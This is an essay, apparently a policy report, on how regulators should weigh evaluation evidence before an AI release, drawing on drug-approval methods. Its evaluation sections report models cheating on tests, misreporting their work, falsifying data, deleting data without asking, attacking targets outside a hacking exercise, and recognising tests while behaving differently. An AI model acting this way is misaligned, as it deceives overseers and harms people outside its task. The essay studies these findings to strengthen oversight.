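Developers also decide when to stop trying to draw out a dangerous capability, and they have a reason to stop while the system still scores poorly, because low scores help justify release. More effort can change the scores greatly, as better tools did for GPT-4 Turbo. A developer should therefore set its testing budget in advance, and a reviewer should ask whether the developer put as much effort into drawing out dangerous capabilities as into the benchmarks it advertises.

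How evaluators score a test can matter even more. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete in half of its attempts, measuring length by the time a person would need. The model often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR treated the attempts in which the model cheated.

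| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tests |

METR published all three figures and called none of them robust. A developer with no rule fixed beforehand could have published whichever suited it.

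Ordinary test design can make a comparison unfair. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra refused far more adversarial prompts than two of its predecessors. Other AI systems had written those prompts specifically to get past earlier GPT models, so the earlier models were bound to do badly, as OpenAI acknowledged. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in training, which helps to show that Astra hadn't merely memorised the attacks. But to compare Astra fairly with the older models, OpenAI would also need prompts written to defeat Astra.

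Blinding has a new use here because the system under test can mislead whoever is judging it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a researcher writing as peralice (2026) at first thought an automatic grader's reports of cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 were errors, because the model's account of its work sounded honest. The code showed that Fable 5.2 had misstated the numbers it used. Graders should probably judge what a model did before reading its account of the work.

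### Leaked questions and faulty grading

SWE-bench Verified, for some time the standard test of programming ability, consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects. Engineers screened the problems before OpenAI published the set in 2024. A model solves a problem if its code passes the project's tests. According to *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

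Leaked problems raise scores and faulty tests lower them, but these errors don't necessarily cancel out and may even reinforce each other. If a test accepts only the fix that the project's programmers originally wrote, a model that remembers that fix will pass while a skilled model that solves the problem differently will fail, so a high score partly measures memory.

Outsiders can rarely check whether a system was trained on the tests used to evaluate it. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 transparency index in which no major developer adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. The problem is worse for safety tests, because training on a leaked test can teach a model to behave well on exactly the prompts that reviewers will use.

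Models can also come across answers during the test. The BrowseComp benchmark tests whether they can find obscure facts on the web, where some of its answers appear in papers and blog posts. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Opus 4.6 recognised which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

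An AI model may have evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise that it is being tested, and may behave differently as a result. A drug can't recognise a test, but patients know they are in a trial and may take their pills more faithfully because somebody is counting them. The placebo group usually does the same, so the two groups can still be compared. Comparing two AI models doesn't remove the problem if one of them recognises tests more often.

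The most direct way to measure a model's ability to recognise tests is to show it transcripts and ask which came from tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Its score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6), and the newest model scored highest in each of three commercial families. An earlier study by Needham and colleagues (2025), with nine models and 1,000 transcripts, found scores of up to 0.83, or 0.95 when the models were working as agents.

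Those figures also depend on the researchers' choices. In the 2026 study, the identity of the model that wrote the real transcripts explained 11.25% of the variation in how test-like they seemed. Every judge found text by Claude models more like real use. The method also assumes that models answer honestly.

Asking a model whether it is being tested shows whether it can recognise a test, but not whether it thinks about tests unprompted. To find that out, researchers search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. The table combines 2025 figures that Li and colleagues collected with newer ones from OpenAI and from *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026).

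| Model | Setting | Share of runs with stated awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Apollo Research's tests for scheming, 2025 | Up to a third |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic's measurements during training, 2025 | Rose from 20% to 80% |
| 11 of 15 reasoning models | Tests of responses to preference cues, 2026 | Below 5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests for deception and sabotage, 2026 | 27.7% |
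| GPT-6 Astra | The same tests and reasoning setting | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same tests, maximum reasoning | 50.6% |

The range is so wide partly because the tests differ. A scenario designed to elicit deception is easier to recognise as a test than an everyday question is.

A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it in its output. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) trained simple detectors, called probes, on the internal activity of six models with public weights. At the best layer of each model, the probe separated test prompts from real ones with a score above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to an honesty test contained no sign that the model recognised the test, and prompts that produced the most test-like internal activity were hardly more likely than others to lead to a remark about being tested. Anthropic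 also reported that Mythos 5 did not always mention it when it recognised a test.

The absence of any mention of testing in a model's reasoning may become even weaker evidence that the model didn't recognise the test. OpenAI told models to write their reasoning in particular ways, such as alternating capital and small letters. In reasoning of a similar length (750 to 1,250 tokens, or word fragments), Astra complied 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. A model with that much control could leave out any mention of being tested.

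### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Recognising a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves, and the evidence on whether it does conflicts. Some experiments alter a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken its awareness of being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Abdelnabi and Salem in which such changes affected safety-relevant behaviour, but the size and direction of the effect varied across models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic suppressed this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model became more likely in some cases to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it.

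By contrast, Knecht and colleagues found in 2026 that inserting or deleting remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. The findings may be compatible, because editing a model's text is a weaker intervention than altering its internal activity. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

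A small experiment by peralice suggests that the effect of telling a model it is being tested can change from one version to the next. In a task that invited cheating, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, used one environment, and told the models about the test, which isn't the same as letting them work it out. Still, if knowing about a test had little effect on one model, a reviewer shouldn't assume the same of the next.

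Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, since it may be less careful in an environment it treats as simulated. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has pointed to security incidents in which models wrongly described their environment as partly simulated before going beyond their instructions. Evaluators therefore can't dismiss bad behaviour in a test just because the model recognised the test.

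Anthropic's newest measurement comes closer to what a reviewer needs to know. In 43% of audit transcripts from Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internals linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little idea whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been. The objection is sound, because a reviewer can't correct a misbehaviour rate without knowing the direction of the error.

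Apollo found that Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo said that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because Astra often recognised that it was being tested and there had been little time for testing. In other words, the likelihood ratio was too close to 1 for the results to count for much. According to the researcher Ivanov, Apollo had reached a similar view of Claude Opus 4.6.

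### Realistic tests and examination of internals

One remedy is to build tests that are hard to distinguish from real use. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to earlier models, removed the last reply from each conversation, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol write new ones. Another AI system simulated the computer tools' responses. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 serious misbehaviours by Astra, such as deleting cloud data without asking, and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

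To check how realistic the rebuilt runs were, OpenAI paired each with its original and asked a model to pick the original. The model picked Astra's rebuilt run 42.6% of the time, whereas a perfect imitation would be picked 50% of the time. Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, although the original runs came from a mixture of models. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than the other model. Stated awareness is therefore unlikely to explain Astra's advantage, but this check can't rule out that Astra recognised tests without saying so.

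Better simulation won't remove some limits of rebuilt tasks. They contain only what past users asked for, so they leave out attackers and any uses that the new model will make possible. The earlier turns also come from other models, and Li and colleagues found that traces of the original writer persisted even after they regenerated up to nine messages.

Connecting a model to the real world can make a test more realistic, at some risk to other people. In a hacking exercise, AISI switched off Mythos 5's cyber safeguards and deliberately left internet access on. The model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer allows internet access as standard. It later tested another model, Astra, with a simulated internet. Astra attacked targets outside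 the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. It often considered that it might be in a simulation, and AISI couldn't tell how much this affected its behaviour.

The other remedy is to examine or alter the model's internals. Hua and colleagues trained a model to add a particular kind of label to its code only when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity, which made it behave during tests more as it did with real users. The method can therefore work on a habit that researchers planted and knew how to look for, but an unknown habit is harder to deal with. Heidari and colleagues' probes did worse than chance at several layers, and strong adjustments made one model return empty answers. If a model behaves badly after such an adjustment, it may be showing its real tendencies or only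 the effects of the damage.

Reviewers should usually ask for realistic tests first, because outsiders can inspect the tasks and judge how realistic they are. Examining the model's internals is more valuable when its good conduct is central to the case for release, because this may detect awareness of being tested that doesn't appear in the model's output. Outsiders can examine the internals only if the developer gives them access.

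### A checklist for the outside reviewer

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time. Many evaluators can only send prompts and read the answers. The fullest access would let them examine the model's internals and retrain it, which would make a dangerous capability harder to miss but would increase the damage from a leak. Time varies from none before release to more than 20 working days. Apollo had three days with Astra. METR (2026) had ten working days with Mythos 5.1, but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks.

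The evaluators' independence is also limited. OpenAI had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Anthropic could veto or redact Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's (2026) *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It made no redactions, and METR says the conclusions didn't change in either case. That is reassuring about those two reports, but readers can't see any report that a developer blocked, just as doctors couldn't see the 22 missing antidepressant trials.

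Some tests are too dangerous to publish. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that a confidential panel should check the evidence from these tests, and that a claim no outsider can check should not count as support for a release. Their proposals were written for scientific papers, but a regulator could apply them to the evidence in a developer's file.

| What to check | Questions for the developer and its testers |
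|---|---|
| Access | Did outsiders test the version that users will get? Could they also switch off its safeguards, read its reasoning and examine its internals? |
| Time | How many working days did they have, and which planned tests did they drop? |
| Independence | Who paid? Who could edit, delay or block the report, and does the tester need the developer's goodwill to see the next model? |
| Protocol | Who fixed the versions, comparison, effort, scoring and stopping rule, and did they do so before seeing results? Who checked the training data for leaked questions? |
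| Failed tests | Does the file list every test, including those the model failed, those the developer abandoned and those the model recognised? Does the list match the computing logs? |

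## Ranking the evidence and deciding how much is enough

Even a developer that answers every question on that checklist will give the regulator a mix of different kinds of evidence. For the water utility, it might include 60 failed attacks on a replica, a trial with 80 volunteers, two red-team reports and a year of records from an older model. Nobody can add these up into one score, so the regulator has to rate each item and work out how they fit together before deciding whether they justify the release.

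### GRADE's reasons for lowering a rating

GRADE gives panels five reasons for lowering a rating, and all five carry over to AI. In 2025 the *BMJ* published a simplified version, Core GRADE, that explains how to apply each one.

Whether a result is precise enough depends on the smallest effect that would matter. In *Core GRADE 2*, Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tell panels to set that effect as a threshold and then check whether the 95% confidence interval crosses it. In their example, pooled trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia found 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 6 to 52 fewer. A panel that sets the threshold at 5 deaths per 1,000 would not lower its rating of the evidence's certainty, because the whole interval is above 5, but a panel that sets it at 10 would. An AI regulator therefore has to decide how much uplift would be worrying before it can judge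 whether an uplift study is precise enough.

Risk of bias covers faults in how researchers designed or ran a study, and the direction of the bias matters. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes trials of the malaria drug primaquine in which doctors knew who was taking it, which should have made them quicker to blame the drug for any symptom. The trials still found no increase in side effects, so the reviewers did not lower the rating. By the same logic, a regulator can usually believe a developer's staff when they report a dangerous capability in their own model, because they had reason to hope they would not find one. The rating should fall when they report finding nothing, because any bias probably favoured that result.

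*Core GRADE 3* (Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues) defines inconsistency as unexplained variability in results across studies. The experiments on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour have this problem, because the effect varied in size and even in direction between models.

Indirectness is a mismatch between the question and the studies available to answer it. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibody treatments reduced deaths, and the World Health Organization recommended them. Then the omicron variant spread, and laboratory tests showed that the antibodies neutralised it much less well. Nobody had found a fault in the trials, but the guideline panel now treated them as very indirect evidence and recommended strongly against the treatments. A new model can make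 last year's uplift study outdated in the same way. Proxy measures are another common source of indirectness, and a poor one can lower the rating of a body of evidence by two levels.

Core GRADE also tells panels to suspect publication bias, the main form of reporting bias, when the available studies are all small and industry paid for most of them. Panels can lower the rating on this basis without identifying a missing study. Much of a typical release file consists of small studies, most of them paid for by industry.

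The Boston laboratory trial starts at high certainty because it was randomised, and with blinded assessors it has no obvious serious bias. But the interval for a language model's effect on the rate of completing all the core tasks runs from 9.9 percentage points worse to 6.9 points better. A panel that thought five points mattered in either direction would lower the rating by two levels, to low, for novices using mid-2025 models. For a model due out in December 2026, the panel would lower it further, to very low, because the evidence is indirect.

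### Reasons for raising a rating

Core GRADE gives two reasons for raising the rating of observational evidence if the studies are otherwise sound. One is a large effect. A panel considers raising the rating by one level if a treatment at least doubles or halves a risk, and by two levels if it changes the risk more than fivefold. The odds of sudden infant death are about 4.5 times as high for babies who sleep on their fronts as for those who sleep on their backs, which justifies raising the rating by one level.

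The other reason is a dose-response gradient, meaning that more of the cause brings more of the effect. If a model gets further into the replica each time testers increase its computing budget, the budget is probably responsible. This reasoning can mislead when another possible cause increases at the same time. Studies once found more pancreatic cancer among people who drank more coffee, but heavy coffee drinkers also smoked more, and smoking was the cause. Similarly, testers who get a bigger computing budget may also get better tools, which could explain some or all of the model's progress.

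A developer can use the large-effect rule to argue that its safeguards work, for example if a filter cuts successful attacks by 95%. The rule doesn't help show that a model does no harm, because that claim is about the absence of an effect.

Core GRADE makes one exception that suits AI agents well. It accepts a study without a control group as high-certainty evidence when the harm almost never happens otherwise. For example, researchers who followed more than 97,000 people after a colonoscopy found 0.85 bowel perforations per 1,000, and perforations almost never happen spontaneously. Similarly, only customers who use an agent can lose files to it, so a complete count of those losses may be enough. But attacks on utilities also happen without AI, so a count of attacks needs a comparison.

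### SecureBio's ranking

SecureBio has proposed a ranking of evidence that AI increases biological risk. Theoretical arguments rank lowest, including expert interviews, forecasts and studies of why past bioweapons programmes failed. These arguments persuaded people to fund better evidence, but they rarely convince sceptics. Benchmarks and other tests of the model rank next, followed by uplift studies in real laboratories. An actual attack or near miss involving AI would be the strongest evidence.

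Regulators should not wait for an attack to provide evidence, and even an attack might not settle the question. SecureBio expects the first people to use AI in an attack to be those who could almost have carried it out unaided, so investigators would struggle to show that AI made the attack possible. The investigations of the 2001 anthrax letters and of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons, took years.

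The practical dispute is about the two middle levels. Critics of benchmarks want uplift studies instead, but SecureBio thinks researchers might manage one large study a year, too few to cover every release. It argues that people who dismiss benchmarks altogether are asking for evidence that the field can't produce within its budgets and release schedules. A reader replying to SecureBio added that a positive result should also apply to later models, because if one model gives people dangerous help, a more capable successor presumably will too. A null result doesn't carry over in the same way, so a developer that relies on one has to keep repeating the study.

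The main objection to any single ranking is that the right order depends on the claim being tested. SecureBio's ranking covers a model's capabilities but not tests of its safeguards, and it treats demonstrations as a way of presenting evidence rather than as a level of their own. Yet one demonstration is better proof that a model can write a working exploit than any trial would be, and an uplift study with the safeguards switched off provides no evidence about whether they hold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also does not give trials the priority they have in medicine, because the science of testing AI is immature. It accepts a broader range of systematic analysis as evidence.

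A single ranking does prevent a developer from choosing whichever standard its existing evidence happens to meet. A regulator can also prevent this by specifying in advance the best feasible evidence for each claim. The ratings in this table are rough judgements of how strongly such evidence could support a claim if the developer collected it well.

| Claim | Strongest feasible evidence | Highest likely certainty |
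|---|---|---|
| The model can do something dangerous | One reproducible demonstration | High |
| The model can't do it | Repeated failures by skilled testers, with safeguards off and more resources than a likely attacker has | Moderate, for attackers with no more resources than that |
| It adds little to what people can already do | A large randomised uplift study of this model against the best existing tools | Moderate |
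| Its safeguards hold | Separate attack campaigns by teams that have reliably found planted weaknesses | Low to moderate |
| It rarely misbehaves in ordinary use | A randomised staged rollout, with reviewers who don't know which model they are judging | High for common lapses, low for rare ones |
| It helps its users | A randomised field trial | High |
| Its release won't lead to more rare, severe attacks | An argument built from the other rows, then monitoring | Low or very low |

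### Combining the evidence in a safety case

The last row requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry introduced the first formal safety cases in 1965. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual structure of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "the model cannot reach the pumps". Evidence is a fact that people can check, such as a log of 60 failed attacks. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

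Writing out the arguments shows which ones are enough on their own and which depend on others. The developer could argue that the model is unable to attack a utility, or that its safeguards would stop anyone from using it to do so. Either argument, if true, would rule out this kind of misuse. The inability argument holds only if the replica resembles real plants, the testers tried as hard as an attacker would, and the model performed at its full ability. If the regulator gives each of these conditions a 90% chance of being true, and they are independent, the argument has about a 73% chance of holding. If the safeguards argument has a 60% chance and fails for unrelated reasons, the chance that at least one argument holds is about 89%.

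In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that most safety cases written by AI researchers begin when the model is finished and conclude that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft makers test their engines too, but their safety cases also rest on decisions made throughout the design. A comparable AI safety case would record, for example, whether the developer removed weapons-related material from the training data. The paper also criticises a published template for giving evidence that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattack without an argument connecting the evidence to that claim. It warns of "paper safety", where a safety case merely rubber-stamps a decision.

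The best reply is that AI developers have less control over what they build than aircraft makers do. Lee and colleagues point out that a model's capabilities emerge from training and developers discover them afterwards, so AI developers have to rely more on late testing. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may not know when that model changes. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many of the numerical methods of safety engineering to work poorly for frontier AI, and their worked example illustrates a better argument but doesn't test whether it leads to safer systems.

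It seems right to start the safety case when training begins. If a developer logs each hazard and its response from then on, the regulator can compare that log with the final safety case. A case assembled in the last two weeks before launch, by people who want to launch, will tend to collect evidence that supports release. The regulator could pay a second team to write the strongest case against release from the same evidence.

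### Working out one decision

Suppose that before seeing a test result, the regulator puts the chance that the system is unacceptable at 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. The test comes back clean, with a likelihood ratio of 0.2. Multiplying the odds by 0.2 makes them 1 to 245, a chance of about 0.4%.

Whether that is low enough depends on the stakes. Call the gain from releasing an acceptable system the benefit, and the net loss from releasing an unacceptable one the harm. Releasing is better than withholding, on average, if

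chance unacceptable × harm < chance acceptable × benefit

With odds of 1 to 245, release is worthwhile only if the harm is less than about 245 times the benefit. Without the test, the limit would have been 49 times the benefit. The table shows how much the limit depends on the starting belief.

| Chance the system is unacceptable, before the test | Limit on harm without the test | Limit after the clean result |
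|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 199 times the benefit | 995 times |
| 2% | 49 times | 245 times |
| 10% | 9 times | 45 times |

If two reviewers agree about the test but start from a 0.5% and a 10% chance of a serious problem, their limits will differ 22-fold. The regulator should therefore also ask for evidence about the starting figure, such as how often independent testers have found serious problems in comparable models.

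The calculation so far compares releasing the model now with never releasing it, but the regulator can also ask for another month of testing. Suppose an acceptable model would bring $1 billion of benefit a month for a year, and an unacceptable one would cause $2,400 billion of harm. The harm is 200 times the year's benefit, so release passes. Another month of testing would cost $1 billion in lost benefit. If the second test has the same likelihood ratio as the first, its errors are unrelated to the first test's, and acceptable models always pass it, it would stop 80% of the unacceptable ones.

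| Choice | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Never release | 0 |
| Release now | $2.2 billion |
| Test for another month, then release if the result is clean | $9.0 billion |

Waiting a month is better than releasing now, which is better than never releasing. Under these assumptions, waiting another month is justified whenever the harm exceeds roughly 300 times the loss from the delay, and here the harm is 2,400 times that loss.

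The formula gives a dollar of harm to a bystander the same weight as a dollar of profit, although the bystander never agreed to the risk. It also stops being useful if the possible harm is treated as unlimited, because then no benefit could justify even a tiny chance of it. Feakins and colleagues suggest that British safety law offers a way around this. The law requires the people responsible for a risk to keep reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. A regulator who applied that rule to the example would also ask for the extra month.

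### Three clean tests that share a flaw

If one clean test divides the odds by five, three divide them by 125 only if each would miss an unacceptable system for different reasons. The 2% chance would then fall to about 0.016%. If all three run on the same unrealistic replica, or the model recognises all three as tests, an unacceptable system that passes one is likely to pass the others.

If an acceptable system always passes and each test misses an unacceptable one 20% of the time, the strength of the evidence from three clean results depends on why the tests miss.

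| Why the tests miss | Combined likelihood ratio | Chance the system is unacceptable | Limit on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely separate reasons | 0.008 | 0.016% | 6,125 times the benefit |
| A shared flaw causes half of each test's misses | 0.10 | 0.21% | 484 times |
| A shared flaw causes all of them | 0.2 | 0.41% | 245 times |

In the middle row, 10% of unacceptable systems pass every test of this kind, so the combined ratio can't fall below 0.1 however many tests the developer runs. In the bottom row, the second and third tests add no evidence. A developer can run all three tests on several models with planted weaknesses to check whether the same models pass each time. Without that check, the regulator should probably treat similar tests as one.

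### Where drug-style approval fits AI badly

Who should make these calculations is a separate question. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine one answer, approval regulation, in which a regulator requires a company to test a product and then uses the results to decide whether the company may sell it. The threat of refusal makes companies test more than they otherwise would. Drug companies also have a reason to behave well over many years, because much of their profit depends on products that the regulator hasn't yet approved.

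Carpenter and Ezell argue that this works for drugs because of conditions that AI doesn't clearly meet. A drug is a fixed molecule, so results from thousands of patients all apply to the same product. Customers can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools, which may change its risks, and it is unclear when the result counts as a new product. Drug regulators also know most of what can go wrong. For example, they routinely check for liver damage and have decades of data on how often it occurs. AI testers mostly look for dangers that someone has already imagined. Similarly, bank stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

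Approval just before release may also come too late. An unapproved drug on a shelf harms almost nobody, but an unreleased model could do harm if thieves stole its weights. A regulator might therefore have to approve large training runs as well, and it would need to know that they were happening. The United States had more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, but AI has no comparable system of inspection.

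Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of an approval system. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data-centre operators could notice it, and high costs may keep the number of developers small enough to supervise. Drug approval developed slowly. A 1906 law let the US government inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but the government began reviewing drugs before sale only in the 1930s and didn't require proof of effectiveness until 1962. AI rules could likewise begin with registration and reporting, then let regulators block releases once tests were good enough to justify it. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge the main weakness of this plan, which is that if the worst harm comes early, there may be no chance to learn from it.

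### The dispute over prior review

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) calls for compulsory review before release. CAISI, the government's testing unit, or government-licensed private auditors would do the reviews. Either option would need a stronger CAISI, with a budget of at least $100 million a year, up from $15 million. Decisions to block a model would expire after a set time and be as reversible as possible. Sexton admits that government review could be slow and that a president could misuse it. Private auditors might approve models without proper scrutiny because the companies they audit would be paying them.

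AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that prior approval is potentially the most powerful point at which to regulate, because a company that can't sell without permission has the strongest reason to comply. It also argues that the FDA's demands produced much of what people now know about how drugs work. It takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency, but it argues that FDA-style review suits particular applications better than the general models underneath them, because nobody can list every harm a general model might cause. A reviewer can partly meet that objection by judging a few severe harms, such as an attack on a utility, without claiming to have covered the rest.

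Critics of requiring approval before release emphasise the harm delay can do. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* cites propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA first approved three years after it became available in Europe. It reports estimates that delays to this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. It argues that officials are too cautious because they are blamed when a drug harms people but not when patients die waiting for one. AI models may be on the market for only 10 to 15 months, and delaying a model could slow progress in every field that would have used it. Requiring approval would also favour large companies that can afford lawyers, and might violate constitutional protection of speech.

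The argument about blame is strong, and a regulator should have to publish its estimate of what people lose from each delay. But the article compares the life of an AI model with the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug. Most of that time goes on research and trials, which no one proposes for AI on that scale, and a one-month review is a much smaller burden. The comparison with patients is also only partly valid, because much of a model's risk falls on people who never chose to use it.

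The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more concerned about arbitrary power. It argues that industry could capture a body able to block releases, and that such a body could punish companies the government dislikes. It cites the June suspension of Fable 5, when the public never learned what made the model too dangerous or what would make it safe enough. Sexton uses the same episode to argue the opposite, that the government already has an informal veto and a law would constrain it. Cato concedes much of this. It considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed but more predictable than the present arrangement, and wants Congress to pass a law with clear limits and oversight.

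The two sides are therefore closer than the phrase "FDA for AI" suggests. Both want published criteria and decisions that a company can challenge, but they disagree about whether a developer should have to wait for permission to release a model. Cato's best argument is that officials can still interpret written criteria to suit the president. Sexton's is that a developer can leave a voluntary system just when its model is most worrying.

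### Who has to prove what

Out of Control reports that Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the Trump administration was considering releasing advanced models only after they had been "proven safe", like drugs. The White House chief of staff then appeared to back away from the idea. Martin Casado, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, has argued by contrast that the government should keep its existing rules until it understands what risks AI adds to those of earlier computer systems.

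For rare, severe harms, neither developers nor regulators can meet a literal burden of proof. Clean test results never prove that a system is safe, and nobody can measure an added risk of catastrophe before a catastrophe has happened. When tests barely change the odds, whichever side has to provide the proof will lose, so the choice of who bears the burden matters more than the evidence. That choice should depend on which mistake would be harder to undo. A regulator might reasonably have to justify delaying a hosted model, which the developer can switch off, but the developer should have to justify publishing weights, which nobody can recall.

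*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) also objects that if governments may regulate only on strong evidence, and companies need not produce any, the evidence may never appear. Companies hold most of the evidence and have little reason to publish what might hurt them. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. The paper notes that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation for years.

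Its solution is to set different standards of evidence for substantive rules and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, and weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone them. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by making them register large models, report their tests and disclose serious incidents. A lack of evidence is a reason to adopt these rules. Food law makes the same distinction between banning an ingredient and requiring a label. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also recommends policies that generate evidence.

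Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, whom Casper and colleagues criticise, can fairly reply that in 2024 they asked for a high standard of evidence only before "highly committal" policy, and that they too supported a registry and incident reporting. Casper and colleagues respond that the proposals were vague about what regulators should do, and that five of the 17 had undisclosed ties to companies. Those ties are a reason to read the group's argument carefully, but they don't refute it.

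Another objection is that reporting rules are more burdensome than their supporters admit and may lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that large developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that if lawmakers later go further because of what the reports show, the reports will have served their purpose. They are less convincing about the quality of the reports, because a company can file hundreds of pages that reveal nothing, which is the "paper safety" that engineers warn about. Reporting rules therefore need to require specific facts. For example, the likelihood ratio of 0.2 in the worked decision depends on how often an unacceptable system would pass the test. Developers rarely publish this rate, and requiring them to measure and report it would not stop them from releasing anything.

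## How accelerated approval tied early access to later proof

A regulator with doubts can approve a product now and require better evidence later. US drug regulators have done this since 1992 through accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug based on a surrogate endpoint while it studies whether the drug actually benefits patients. FDA's *CDER Drug and Biologic Accelerated Approvals Based on a Surrogate Endpoint* (2025) lists 333 such approvals by the agency's drug centre through 30 June 2025. Enough of them have now ended, in success or failure, to show how often the later evidence arrived.

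### The bargain of 1992

Companies had to prove that a drug worked before they could sell it, so AIDS patients died while long trials ran. The FDA responded by accepting a measure that changes sooner, such as a patient's count of the immune cells that the virus destroys. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) describes how this route later spread to cancer and rare diseases. The route also became a way for small companies to start earning money before they could afford a large trial.

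A drug qualifies if it treats a serious condition and offers something that existing treatments don't. The company must show that the drug is safe enough for its use and that it changes a surrogate measure "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. Neither the law nor the FDA defines "reasonably likely", according to the health department's inspector general in *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (HHS OIG, 2025).

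For cancer drugs, the surrogate is usually the share of patients whose tumours shrink. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) covers 133 early approvals that the FDA had since confirmed or withdrawn. The main trial had no comparison group in 90 of them, and the median trial had 130 patients.

After approval, the company must run a confirmatory study. If the study succeeds, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If it fails or never happens, the FDA can withdraw the approval. Nothing happens automatically when a study is late, so the drug stays on sale until the FDA acts or the company withdraws it.

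### Emergency and conditional authorisation

People often confuse accelerated approval with two other ways of selling a medicine on incomplete evidence.

| | US accelerated approval | US emergency use authorisation | EU conditional marketing authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | A serious condition that existing treatments don't handle well | A declared emergency, with no adequate approved alternative available | An unmet medical need, mainly in serious or rare diseases and emergencies |
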